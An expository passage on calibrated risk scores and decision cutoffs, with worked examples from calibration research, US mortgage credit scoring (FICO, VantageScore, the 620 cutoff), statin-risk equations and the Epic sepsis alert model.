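Noarov and Roth (2026) point out in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* that randomised scores make a model harder to audit and can give two identical people different scores. Fixing the random choices in advance can ruin calibration. In their example, half of all cases are of a type that is never positive, and the other half are of a type that is always positive. The model usually scores the first type at 1/3 and the second at 2/3, but swaps the scores a third of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, because a third of the cases scored 1/3 are positive,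 as are two thirds of those scored 2/3. If each type always receives the same one of these two scores, the expected calibration error is at least 1/6.

Gibbs and Tibshirani (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses*, showed how to avoid randomness without much more data, provided that each decider takes the best action its score implies. Noarov and Roth extended this to a wider range of losses. The original route to omniprediction, *multicalibration*, requires scores to be calibrated within many overlapping groups at once. Gibbs and Tibshirani proved that it inevitably needs more data, and methods of this type also did worse in their tests on simulated data and sales forecasts.

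The guarantee always depends on which models are included in the comparison. Doing about as well as the best of all possible models would require learning each case's true risk. With ten inputs and a risk that could vary gradually with them in any way, halving the average error in the risk estimates can take about 4,096 times as much data.

### Measures that a finite sample can estimate

A supplier that wants to promise low regret must first measure calibration, which is difficult when almost every case has a different score. In *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) consider a perfectly calibrated model whose scores are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. Each score appears only once in a sample, so the observed frequency of the outcome at that score is either 0 or 1. Every score then looks wrong by at least 1/3, however large the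 sample. They prove that no calibration measure can both bound the regret of every decision-maker who takes scores at face value and approach zero as the sample from a calibrated model grows.

Rossellini and colleagues respond by limiting which alternative rules count towards regret, because an unrestricted comparison includes absurd ones, such as carrying an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. For each range of scores, they add up outcome minus score over the cases in that range and divide by the total number of cases. Their *cutoff calibration error* is the largest absolute value this gives for any range. No decider can gain more than twice this amount by moving their cutoff. The error does not capture all the possible gains if a higher score sometimes means a lower risk. When Bairaktari and colleagues simulated such models, the error no longer tracked regret.

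In *Efficient Calibration for Decision Making*, Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues (2025) determine which ways of reinterpreting a score allow regret to be estimated. Regret can be estimated when the allowed reinterpretations all preserve the order of the scores, or when each crosses any given level only a limited number of times. It can't be estimated when every gradually changing reinterpretation is allowed, because a gradual curve can still cross a cutoff any number of times.

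They also show that a common method of recalibration works for every decider at once. The method, called *pool adjacent violators*, merges neighbouring groups of scores until the observed frequency never falls as the score rises. If equal groups scored 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have frequencies of 0.05, 0.25 and 0.15, it merges the last two and gives both a score of 0.2. With enough data, each decider does almost as well as it would with the best order-preserving correction for its own costs, and the supplier doesn't need to know those costs.

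Bairaktari and colleagues instead change how the decider uses the score. To compute their measure, *soft-binned calibration decision loss* (SCDL), they round scores to a grid and estimate the worst decider's loss from the rounded scores. A finer grid keeps more information but leaves fewer cases at each point, so they choose a spacing that roughly matches the measured loss. Any decider who rounds scores in the same way has regret of at most four times the SCDL. The rounding is random, but always rounding down gives a similar guarantee and treats identical scores the same way.

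*Smooth calibration error* is another measure that a sample can estimate well. It averages outcome minus score using weights that change only gradually with the score, so tiny changes to the scores barely affect it. For the same reason, it doesn't protect deciders by itself. In an example adapted from Rossellini and colleagues, three quarters of cases are positive, and a model scores every positive at 0.749 and every negative at 0.751. Giving everyone 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated, and every score is within 0.001 of that, so the smooth calibration error is tiny. Yet a decider with a cutoff of 0.75 gets every case wrong and loses 0.375 per case.

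Adding random noise to the scores helps. With noise of up to 0.03 in either direction, this decider would act on about half of each group and lose about 0.19, roughly what it would lose if everyone scored 0.75. *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated* (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier, general result. With the right amount of noise, a decider loses more than it would with the nearest calibrated predictions by at most on the order of the square root of the smooth calibration error. The paper extends the comparison to similar predictions that aren't calibrated. But noise has the drawback that Noarov and Roth identified, since chance decides what happens to people near the cutoff.

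The table, based on the comparison by Bairaktari and colleagues, shows how quickly each estimate's error shrinks as the number of test cases *n* grows.

| Measure | What a low value rules out | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration decision loss | High regret when taking scores at face value | Does not shrink |
| Cutoff calibration error | Large gains from moving the cutoff | 1/√*n* |
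| Calibration error of grouped scores | High regret for deciders who group scores the same way | 1/*n*^(1/3) |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | High regret for deciders who add suitable noise | 1/*n*^(1/4) |
| SCDL | High regret for deciders who round scores the same way | (log *n*)/√*n* |

These rates leave out constants, so they don't show which measure is best for a test set of a few thousand cases. In the experiments by Bairaktari and colleagues, SCDL varied least from sample to sample in most settings. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) introduces another measure, rankECE, and argues that it can be estimated from samples and also guarantees good decisions.

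### Moving the cutoff when scores may be wrong

A decider who expects some miscalibration can also protect itself. Rothblum and Yona look for the cutoff that minimises the worst possible regret. In their earlier example, the cutoff is 0.05 and a patient scores 0.04. If no score is wrong by more than 0.07, the patient's true risk is between 0 and 0.11. Treating the patient loses at most 0.05, if the risk is 0, while withholding treatment loses up to 0.11 − 0.05 = 0.06, so the doctor should treat.

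If α is the largest possible error in a score and the usual cutoff *t* is below α, the same reasoning gives a new cutoff of

2*t* − α,

or zero if that is negative. The doctor's cutoff falls to 0.03. It moves because a risk can't be less than zero, so a low score has more room to be too low than too high. Cutoffs above 1 − α rise in the same way, and those between α and 1 − α stay where they are. A decider with a cutoff of 0.3 should therefore ignore possible errors of 0.07.

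If the decider knows only that the average error is at most α, some scores could be much further out. A cutoff below α then becomes

1 + α − α/*t*,

or the lowest score on the scale if that is higher. With an average error of up to 0.051, the doctor's cutoff would fall from 0.05 to about 0.03. With 0.07, it would fall to the bottom of the scale.

Rothblum and Yona tested the adjustment on data from 2,159 patients with brain injuries, 23% of whom died within six months. Their model was well calibrated overall but much less so for patients who had been short of oxygen. At some cutoffs, doctors would have done better for those patients without the model. Allowing for an average error of 0.2 largely removed that harm. But when they had plenty of training data, allowing for too much error made decisions considerably worse. A decider therefore needs a realistic estimate of the error for its own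 patients, which a supplier's overall calibration figure may not provide.

### What the guarantees assume

A calibration test protects deciders only if their cases resemble those in the test. In the earlier example of a supplier whose test population had fewer positives, the scores were accurate in the test, but the expected calibration error among the decider's cases was 0.081. Methods that update after every forecast avoid this assumption, but they require every outcome, and a lender can't observe outcomes for the applicants it refuses.

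The guarantees also assume that deciders act rationally on the score, rather than leaving an unsuitable default cutoff in place. Some of the newer results hold only if the decider also rounds the scores or adds noise in a particular way, which the supplier may have no way to ensure.

Decisions can also affect outcomes. If doctors treat everyone with a high risk of heart attack and the treatment works, fewer of those patients will have heart attacks, and accurate scores will look too high. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for this, so its predictions of a decider's losses could be wrong.

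A score can have low regret without being informative. A model that gives every case the overall positive rate has no calibration decision loss, even though it can't tell the cases apart. Omniprediction would rule out such a model if the class of rivals included a more informative one, but it can't make up for inputs that contain little information about who is at risk.

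## Credit scores sold to many lenders

A credit score condenses a person's borrowing record into a number that helps lenders judge whether the person will repay. The best-known US scores come from FICO, which builds its models on the files of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. Scores usually run from 300 to 850, with higher numbers for safer borrowers. Many lenders buy the same score, but each chooses its own cutoff and refuses applicants who score below it. To derive that cutoff from its costs, a lender needs to know what risk each score represents.

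### How points encode odds

Score builders often choose a scale on which a fixed number of extra points doubles the odds of repayment:

score = offset + (PDO / ln 2) × ln(odds of repayment).

PDO stands for "points to double the odds", and the offset is a constant added to every score. Suppose the PDO is 20 and a score of 600 means odds of 30 to 1, so that 30 borrowers repay for each one who defaults. PDO / ln 2 is then about 28.85 and ln 30 is about 3.40, so the offset is about 502. A score of 620 means odds of 60 to 1, and 640 means 120 to 1.

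The lender can now use its costs to choose a cutoff score. If it loses 60 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, it breaks even when the odds of repayment are 60 to 1, a default risk of 1 in 61, or 1.6%. It should therefore set its cutoff at 620.

In practice, the odds of repayment can rise much more slowly than doubling every 20 points. Glowacki, Huff and Ludden (2025), in *“Lender choice” introduces a bias to default rates for mortgage underwriting*, analysed 45 million US mortgages for the actuarial firm Milliman. They counted a loan as a default if the borrower ever fell 90 days behind. The default rate was 11.3% for borrowers who scored 640 to 659 on Classic FICO, the version that mortgage lenders use, and 2.1% for those who scored 760 to 779. The odds of repayment therefore rose about sixfold over 120 points, or doubled roughly every 47 points. At that rate, 20 extra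 points raised the odds by only about a third. The data cover only approved loans, and lenders probably require other safeguards when they accept a low score, such as a large deposit, which would reduce the difference in default rates between low and high scorers.

### When the odds drift

The odds at a given score also change over time. Suppose a downturn halves them at every score in the first example.

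| Score | Odds before | Default risk before | Odds after | Default risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 30 to 1 | 3.2% | 15 to 1 | 6.3% |
| 620 | 60 to 1 | 1.6% | 30 to 1 | 3.2% |
| 640 | 120 to 1 | 0.8% | 60 to 1 | 1.6% |

To keep the same risk at its cutoff, a lender must raise the cutoff from 620 to 640. The supplier may have changed nothing, and the score may still rank borrowers as well as before.

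The Milliman data contain a large shift of this kind. Mortgages made in 2014 had an average Classic FICO score of 750, and 3.7% defaulted. Those made in 2018 had an average score of 747, and 6.0% defaulted. The odds of repayment fell from about 26 to 1 to about 16 to 1, and the three-point drop in the average score explains very little of that. If the odds double every 47 points, a lender would have needed to raise its cutoff by roughly 30 points to stay at the 2014 level of risk.

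Much of the increase came from the pandemic, when borrowers lost their jobs and lenders let many of them pause payments. No lender could have predicted that from a score in 2018. Lenders discover drift when borrowers stop paying, and by then they have made many more loans at the old cutoff. A lender can raise its cutoff when it expects a recession, but if the recession doesn't come, it will have refused people who would have repaid.

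### The jump at 620

Lenders' own behaviour can change the odds too, as economists found when they studied the best-known cutoff in US mortgage lending, a FICO score of 620. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are government-backed companies that buy mortgages from lenders. In the 1990s they released research showing that borrowers with scores below 620 accounted for about half of defaults, according to The New Republic's *Maybe Securitization Didn't Cause the Crisis*. In 1995 Freddie Mac advised lenders to review applications from these borrowers with particular caution. A chart of the number of mortgages at each score later showed a sharp jump at 620.

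In *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?*, Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2010) used the jump as a natural experiment to test whether lenders took less care over loans they expected to sell to investors in bundles, a practice called securitisation. They studied subprime mortgages, which went to riskier borrowers, and concentrated on low-documentation loans, for which the borrower supplied little proof of income. Borrowers with scores of 619 and 621 should be almost identical, with very slightly fewer defaults at 621. But investors were more willing to buy loans above 620, so lenders had less reason to check those borrowers for problems that the score didn't reveal.

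The bundles contained roughly twice as many low-documentation loans just above 620 as just below it. About 5% of all these loans defaulted within two years, and the rate was roughly half a percentage point to one point higher just above 620 than just below it. Loans with full documentation had a similar jump in numbers at 600 but no jump in defaults. This fits the theory, because investors could see most of what the lender knew about those borrowers.

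Keys and colleagues found evidence in Georgia and New Jersey that lenders relaxed at 620 because the loans were easier to sell, rather than for reasons of their own. Laws against predatory lending had made mortgages harder to sell in both states. The gap in defaults disappeared while the laws were in force and returned after the states weakened them.

Bubb and Kaufman argue in *Securitization and Moral Hazard* that the cutoff came from lenders following the advice of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. A thorough check costs about the same for every applicant but prevents more losses among risky ones. Even a lender that plans to keep all its loans may therefore thoroughly check only applicants below a certain score, and the advice made 620 an obvious choice. Defaults would then jump at 620 whether or not loans above it were easier to sell.

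To separate the two explanations, Bubb and Kaufman looked at whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans just above the line. The 2010 study couldn't observe this share directly because it used loans that lenders had already sold, but Bubb and Kaufman's data included loans still on lenders' books. In their main sample of loans that met Fannie Mae's and Freddie Mac's standards, the number of loans and the default rate both jumped at 620, but the share sold did not.

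Keys and colleagues replied that this analysis mixed loans bundled by private firms with loans bought by Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and that the 620 rule applied only to low-documentation loans. In *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (2012), Keys, Seru and Vig added data on loans that banks had kept and again found an effect among low-documentation subprime loans, where lenders responded both to the share of loans they could sell and to how quickly they could sell them. Bubb and Kaufman disagreed. In the 2014 version of *Securitization and moral hazard*, they report that lenders changed their screening at cutoffs even where the probability of selling a loan stayed the same, and conclude that such cutoffs can't show what securitisation did to lending standards.

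The two accounts may each be right about a different part of the market. Selling loans probably did matter to subprime lenders, given the evidence from Georgia and New Jersey, but it was probably not the only reason for the cutoff, because loan sales did not jump there. Both sides agree that lenders screened applicants less carefully above 620, which is enough to change what the score means.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan with a score of 619 and another 1,000 with a score of 620. In each group, 900 have a 4% risk of default, and 100 have unstable incomes that the score doesn't capture and a 14% risk, so the average risk is 5%. The lender checks incomes only for scores below 620, so it refuses the 100 people with unstable incomes at 619 but lends to everyone at 620. Of the 900 loans at 619, 36 default (4%), and of the 1,000 loans at 620, 50 default (5%), so the higher score has the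 higher default rate. On a scale where 20 points double the odds of repayment, the difference is worth about 7 points.

A given score still indicates the same risk as before among applicants, but not among borrowers, who are the only people whose outcomes the lender and the supplier can observe. A supplier that refitted its model to these loans would find that borrowers with a score of 619 were safer than those with 620. If it adjusted the scores to match, it would understate the risk of applicants below 620 for any lender that didn't make the same checks.

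Fannie Mae's rules still referred to a minimum credit score of 620 long after the financial crisis. The company did not remove the reference for loans that go through its automated underwriting software until November 2025, according to the change log in its *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026).

### VantageScore beside FICO

For decades, Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required lenders to supply a Classic FICO score, if one was available, with each mortgage they sold to the two companies. A 2018 law required the companies' regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA), to create a process for approving newer models. In 2022 the FHFA approved FICO 10T and VantageScore 4.0, which comes from a company owned by the three credit bureaus. Both models use additional information such as rent payments.

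Lenders were originally going to have to supply both new scores with every loan. FHFA put the change on hold in January 2025 after the industry objected to the timetable, and that July it announced that lenders could choose between Classic FICO and VantageScore 4.0. FHFA's *Credit Scores* reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac began accepting VantageScore from a limited group of lenders in April 2026 and from all their approved lenders on 9 September. A lender may choose a different model for each loan but must use the same one for every borrower on it. FICO 10T isn't yet available for loans sold to the two companies. According to Fannie Mae's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*, 37% of the conventional mortgage applications that lenders entered into its underwriting software in September 2026 included a VantageScore.

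FICO and VantageScore both range from 300 to 850, but a score of 700 may not mean the same risk on each. Each company has a commercial interest in how the scores compare. Glowacki and colleagues could make their own comparison because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had published both scores and the repayment records for past loans. The last column of the table shows what happens if the lender always submits the higher score.

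| Score | Default rate, Classic FICO | Default rate, VantageScore 4.0 | Default rate, higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 640 | 13.6% | 14.9% | 18.3% |
| 640–659 | 11.3% | 10.8% | 14.7% |
| 680–699 | 7.1% | 7.1% | 9.5% |
| 700–719 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 7.2% |
| 720–739 | 4.2% | 4.1% | 5.2% |
| 760–779 | 2.1% | 2.6% | 2.9% |
| 780 or above | 1.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% |

Classic FICO and VantageScore scores mean nearly the same thing from 640 to about 740. A cutoff of 700 would have let through 38.9 million of these loans on Classic FICO and 39.1 million on VantageScore, and about 2.4% would have defaulted in either case. The scores differ at the top of the scale, where a cutoff of 780 would have let through a third more loans on VantageScore, with a default rate of 1.4% compared with 1.1% on Classic FICO.

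These figures cover only loans that lenders had already approved using Classic FICO. Somebody with a VantageScore of 650 appears in the data only if a lender was satisfied with their FICO score and the rest of their application. The scores could differ more among people whom lenders refused because of a low FICO score, who are also the people who might now get loans under the new model.

Even where the averages match, lenders would select different borrowers depending on which score they used. About 60% of borrowers with Classic FICO scores from 680 to 699 had a VantageScore of at least 700. Their default rate was 5.5%, compared with 9.6% for the others in that FICO band. A buyer that saw both scores could therefore judge the risk much better than one that saw only FICO. This was an advantage of the original plan.

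Letting lenders pick one score wastes some of that information and introduces a bias. Both scores contain errors, and the higher of the two is more likely to be too high. Lenders have good reason to choose the higher score because it usually means a lower fee, and the bureaus have offered VantageScore free to lenders that buy a FICO score. If every lender did this, the average score would be 20 points above Classic FICO, and default rates would be about 30% higher at the same score, even though no borrower had become riskier and the overall default rate was still 3.3%. In the 680–699 band, for example, about 1.8 million relatively safe loans would move to higher bands, and about 625,000 riskier ones would move in from lower bands.

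The 30% is probably an upper estimate for now, since not every lender obtains both scores. The result holds when Glowacki and colleagues leave out defaults from the pandemic. In *Five Fatal Flaws*, Pacheco, VantageScore's chief data scientist, objects that a different Milliman study, on FICO 10T, treated every modified loan as a credit failure. This objection doesn't carry over directly to the analysis of lender choice, which counts only borrowers who fell 90 days behind. Milliman's *Evaluating lender choice in mortgage credit risk* (Glowacki, Huff and Nunez Magana, 2026) extends the analysis to the three scores that lenders will have once FICO 10T arrives. A third score gives lenders another chance to find one that is too high.

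Fannie Mae's first fee schedule for all lenders charged the same fee for a VantageScore as for a Classic FICO score 20 points lower. For a $400,000 mortgage covering 80% of a home's price, the fee was $5,500 for a FICO score of 710 or a VantageScore of 730. That roughly suited a lender that always picked the higher score, because its loans in the 720–739 band would default at 5.2%, close to the 5.5% for Classic FICO loans from 700 to 719. But a lender that used VantageScore for every loan would pay the same fee on loans that defaulted at only 4.1%. The right fee for a score of 730 depends on how the lender chose which score to submit, and Fannie Mae can't tell that from the score alone.

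The schedule lasted three weeks, until Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac aligned their fees across the two models on 30 September 2026. FHFA describes this as a consistent approach to pricing. Lenders can still choose whichever model gives the lower fee on a particular loan.

Mortgage insurers, which cover part of the loss if a borrower with a small deposit defaults, can also choose between scores. They must hold more assets against riskier loans, and Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) has a separate table of requirements for each score. An insurer that receives both scores may decide which to use. If the mortgage is for more than 90% and up to 95% of the home's value, the basic requirement is 12.96% of the insured risk for a Classic FICO score of 680 to 699, and 10.50% for 700 to 719. A borrower's two scores can therefore affect both the price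 of the loan and the assets the insurer must hold, and a different company chooses the score in each case.

### What supervisors expect of a bank that buys a model

A bank can't easily check a score when somebody else owns the formula. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on this and other risks from models. In the guidance, known as SR 11-7, the agencies told banks to get evidence from the vendor about how a model worked and where it might fail, and to validate their own use of it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, the third main bank supervisor, adopted the guidance in 2017.

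The three agencies replaced it with a more flexible text on 17 April 2026. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdraws that agency's 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models. The agencies expect the new text to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it can also apply to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. It excludes generative AI and AI agents, which the agencies consider too new and fast-changing, but covers other kinds of AI. The OCC says the agencies plan to ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

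The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* says that a vendor selling a model to a bank may keep its code, data or methods secret. The bank should still understand the model's design, the data behind it and how well it performs. It should also compare the model's results with actual outcomes and keep checking that the model suits its purpose. The bank can do this work itself or hire someone else.

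A lender in the earlier downturn that compared scores with repayments would eventually find that a score of 620 had come to mean odds of 30 to 1. It could then raise its cutoff to 640 or apply what the guidance calls an overlay, an adjustment to the model's output, such as subtracting 20 points from every score.

It is less clear how far the guidance covers the cutoff itself. The definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so a bare rule to refuse anyone below 620 might fall outside it. But the agencies define model risk to include harm from decisions that rely on a model's output. They also warn that even an accurate model can be very risky if a bank misuses it, so a sensible bank would test the score and the cutoff together.

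The agencies won't criticise a bank merely for departing from the guidance, but they can still act if poor model management leads to illegal or unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell lists this disclaimer among the main changes from the 2011 guidance, along with streamlined expectations for checking vendors' models. A bank that wants more information from a powerful supplier may now find it harder to argue that its regulator insists on it.

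The guidance also defines model risk in terms of financial harm, so it barely covers the case of a creditworthy applicant who is wrongly refused. It doesn't apply to the many US mortgage lenders that aren't banks. Lenders that sell loans to Fannie Mae, including non-banks, have to consider Fannie Mae's separate framework for the use of AI and machine learning, which appears in its *Selling Policy Communications* for April 2026.

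### Who gives a refused borrower reasons

In the US, the lender must explain a refusal, even if it relied on a score it bought. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, a lender generally has 30 days from receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must give the main specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant's score was too low isn't enough.

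The Fair Credit Reporting Act, which also covers tenant scores, adds duties when a lender relies on a credit report. The lender must name the agency that supplied the report and state that the agency didn't make the decision. If the lender used a credit score, it must disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute any mistakes. In the European Union, the SCHUFA ruling can also place duties on the company that produces the score.

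The lender depends on the supplier for part of this explanation, because the supplier knows which factors lowered the score, such as high card balances or a short credit history. Knowing these factors can help an applicant correct an error or improve a future score, but it doesn't explain the cutoff.

Suppose an applicant scores 630 just after the lender has raised its cutoff from 620 to 640 because of a downturn. The denial notice may correctly list high card balances and a short credit history. A year earlier, the lender would have approved the applicant with the same balances and history. The lender doesn't have to disclose its cutoff or say that it has changed, so the applicant may never learn that the higher cutoff led to the denial.

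## Heart-risk equations and sepsis alerts

A lender can raise its own cutoff when more borrowers default, but US doctors deciding whether to prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, rely on a cutoff that a committee sets in a national guideline and may not revise for years. Hospitals that buy software to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, choose their own score for triggering an alert, and many do so without first testing the software on their own patients.

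### Equations that overestimated heart risk

In 2013 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association issued guidelines recommending the Pooled Cohort Equations, which estimate a person's ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke from age, sex, race, blood pressure, cholesterol, smoking and diabetes. Under the guidelines, doctors were to recommend a statin to most people aged 40 to 75 with an estimated risk of at least 7.5%.

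The developers had fitted the equations to about 25,000 people in five research studies. According to *Changes in statin therapy eligibility under the 2026 versus 2018 dyslipidemia guidelines*, the equations overestimated risk in later patients by 40% to 80%. A patient with a score of 7.5% therefore had a true risk of about 4.2% to 5.4%.

The AHA introduced a replacement, the PREVENT equations, in 2023. They draw on records of more than 3 million people, leave out race, add a measure of kidney function and cover ages 30 to 79. *Impact of the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline on ASCVD Reclassification and Statin Recommendations* (Murphy, Hershey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two sets of equations in 6,098 people followed for a median of ten years. The two sets ranked people almost equally well, with a C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for studies with follow-up) of 0.730 for the old equations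 and 0.727 for PREVENT. But depending on the risk category, the number of heart attacks and strokes was 50% to 64% of what the old equations predicted, compared with 81% to 115% of what PREVENT predicted.

People in this cohort had also contributed data to PREVENT, which may have made it look better than it is. However, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, also found that PREVENT outperformed the old equations in 361,778 primary-care patients.

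PREVENT's lower scores may partly reflect treatment. A doctor considering a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. Suppose a group of patients has an 8% risk without treatment, and half of them start statins, which cut their risk by a quarter. The group's average risk is then 7%. An equation fitted to their outcomes would give the next such patient a risk of 7%, which is below a cutoff of 7.5%.

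*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (2025) reports that the developers of PREVENT did not fully account for statin use during follow-up. Among patients who took no statins, PREVENT underestimated risk, and the older Pooled Cohort Equations came closer. People who stay off statins may differ from those who start them in ways that neither model accounts for, which could confound the comparison.

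### New scores under the old cutoff

An AHA scientific statement on PREVENT allowed for using the new scores within existing guidelines. Diao, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Projected Changes in Statin and Antihypertensive Therapy Eligibility*, estimated what would happen if doctors did so and kept the 7.5% cutoff. They applied both sets of equations to 7,765 adults from a national health survey, weighted to represent the US population. The number of people taking statins or qualifying for them would fall from 81.8 million to 67.5 million. The 14.3 million who would no longer qualify had a median risk of 10.4% on the old equations and 5.3% on PREVENT.

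To estimate the medical effect, the researchers assumed that people would keep following the guidelines at the current rate. About 40.5% of those who qualify for a statin to prevent a first heart attack or stroke take one, so about 5.8 million fewer people would be on statins. Their risk is around 5%, and statins prevent about a quarter of heart attacks and strokes, so about 77,000 more heart attacks and strokes would occur over ten years. Including blood-pressure drugs, for which doctors used the same equations with a 10% cutoff, brings the total to 107,000. There would also be about 58,000 fewer cases of diabetes, a side effect of statins.

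Anderson, Wilson and colleagues (2024) reached a similar result in *Atherosclerotic Cardiovascular Disease Risk Estimates Using the Predicting Risk of Cardiovascular Disease Events Equations*. Their sample was 3,785 adults aged 40 to 75, according to U.S. Medicine's *VA Researchers Helped Lead Study on Overestimation of ASCVD Risk*. They estimated that the number of people qualifying for statins would fall from 45.4 million to 28.3 million, and that 17.3 million would lose their recommendation. The 17.3 million include 4.1 million who were already taking statins, whom Diao and colleagues counted as still eligible. The proportional effect is much larger among people not yet on statins. In *Impact of PREVENT Cardiovascular Risk Equations on Statin Eligibility by Subgroup*, eligibility fell by 78.2% among 36,430 such patients at Vanderbilt's primary-care clinics.

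A 7.5% cutoff on the old scores selected people whose true risk was above roughly 4% to 5%. Keeping that cutoff with accurate scores would have selected only people whose true risk was above 7.5%. By the earlier formula for deriving a cutoff from the harm of each kind of error, a cutoff at a true risk of 4.5% implies that failing to treat someone who will have a heart attack or stroke is about 21 times as bad as treating someone who won't. A cutoff at 7.5% implies that it is about 12 times as bad. Doctors would have moved from the first ratio to the second without anyone having argued for the change.

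The old practice wasn't necessarily right. Diao and colleagues point out that the 7.5% cutoff came from randomised trials, so it shouldn't depend on which equation a doctor uses. If it is the right cutoff for true risk, the old equations led doctors to recommend statins to millions of people who didn't need them. But the researchers also cite analyses suggesting that statins do more good than harm at risks below 7.5%, or even below 5%.

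### Lower cutoffs in the 2026 guideline

The ACC, the AHA and other medical societies changed the cutoffs when they adopted PREVENT in their March 2026 cholesterol guideline. The table compares the old risk categories with the new rules, as summarised by Khan and Eaton in *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*.

| Ten-year risk | Old equations | PREVENT | Treatment under the 2026 guideline |
|---|---|---|---|
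| Low | Below 5% | Below 3% | Lifestyle advice; a statin is reasonable for some people aged 30–59 |
| Borderline | 5% to 7.5% | 3% to 5% | Consider a statin after discussion |
| Intermediate | 7.5% to 20% | 5% to 10% | Start a statin |
| High | 20% or above | 10% or above | Start a high-intensity statin |

The exception for younger adults covers those with raised cholesterol or a 30-year risk of at least 10%.

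Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026) gives three reasons for the new cutoffs. PREVENT's estimates are about 40% to 50% lower than the old ones, a 3% cutoff on PREVENT covers about as many people as a 5% cutoff did before, and statins did more good than harm in trials where the ten-year risk was at least 3%. The first two reasons matter only if the goal is to keep treating a similar number of people, while the trial evidence would support a 3% cutoff regardless of past practice.

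*Statin Recommendations among US Adults with the 2026 Dyslipidemia Guidelines* (Diao, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) separates the effects of the new equations and the new cutoffs, using survey data on 24,199 adults. Switching to PREVENT with the 7.5% cutoff would leave 10.4 million fewer people taking statins or firmly recommended them. Lowering the cutoff to 5% would restore 7.4 million, for a net loss of 3.0 million. If the weaker recommendations are also counted, eligibility would rise by 20.8 million, mainly because of the 30-year test. The American College of Cardiology's *Long-Term ASCVD Risk Drives Expanded Statin Eligibility By 2026 Dyslipidemia Guideline* (2026) reports a similar estimate of nearly 25 million.

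In Murphy and colleagues' cohort, 506 people lost a firm recommendation and 215 gained one. Of the 506, 25 (4.9%) had a heart attack or stroke within ten years. That rate is almost exactly the new cutoff, so the 506 seem to have been borderline cases. But statin use rose during the study and may have lowered the rate.

The AHA produced the PREVENT equations and helped write the guideline, so it was well placed to change the score and the cutoff together. Even so, the new cholesterol cutoffs came more than two years after the equations.

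### Error rates when everyone has the same cutoff

The new guideline affects some groups more than others. Among Black participants in the same cohort, the share with a firm statin recommendation fell from 65.2% to 55.1%, more than twice the fall for the whole cohort. One way to check a rule's fairness is to compare how often it misses people in each group who later have a heart attack or stroke, but this comparison can mislead when doctors start treatment at the same level of risk for everyone.

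Suppose a perfectly calibrated equation estimates everyone's risk as either 4% or 12%, and doctors treat anyone at or above 7.5%. In one group of 1,000 people, 500 have the higher risk, and in another group the same size, 200 do.

| | 500 at higher risk | 200 at higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Heart attacks and strokes without treatment | 80 | 56 |
| Of these, in people the rule leaves untreated | 20 (25%) | 32 (57%) |
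| People treated who would have stayed well | 440 of 920 (48%) | 176 of 944 (19%) |

The error rates are very different, even though people with the same risk get the same treatment. To bring the rates closer together, doctors would have to leave some people with a 12% risk untreated in the first group or treat some people with a 4% risk in the second.

Researchers used data on 25,619 people from six heart studies to train a model to have similar error rates, at the old cutoffs of 7.5% and 20%, in four groups defined by race and sex. Differences between the groups in the false-positive rate at 7.5% shrank, but calibration became much worse. People who scored 7.5% had a true risk of about 4%, and those who scored 20% had a true risk of about 44%. For a model trained without this requirement, the true risks were about 6% and 19%. Recalibrating the scores separately for each group improved calibration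 at 7.5% in all four, but it widened the differences in the share of cases missed.

For PREVENT, the accuracy of the scores near the cutoff in each group therefore matters more. The evidence for Black patients is mixed. Murphy and colleagues found 94% to 111% of the expected number of heart attacks and strokes among Black participants, but they cite recent data showing that PREVENT underestimates risk in young Black adults.

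### The Epic Sepsis Model in 2021

Epic Systems, which supplies electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The model scores patients from 0 to 100, and the hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 from tests at three sites.

In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published an independent test of a sepsis alert model, covering 27,697 patients and 38,455 hospital stays. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUROC was only 0.63. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of stays but caught 33% of the sepsis cases, and 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

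Epic replied that the researchers had tested a hypothetical set-up, without the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. It argued that a cutoff of 6 would suit a rapid-response team willing to check many patients, while a higher cutoff would give ward staff fewer false alarms. But a higher cutoff could not have caught more than 33% of cases, and changing the cutoff does not change the AUROC.

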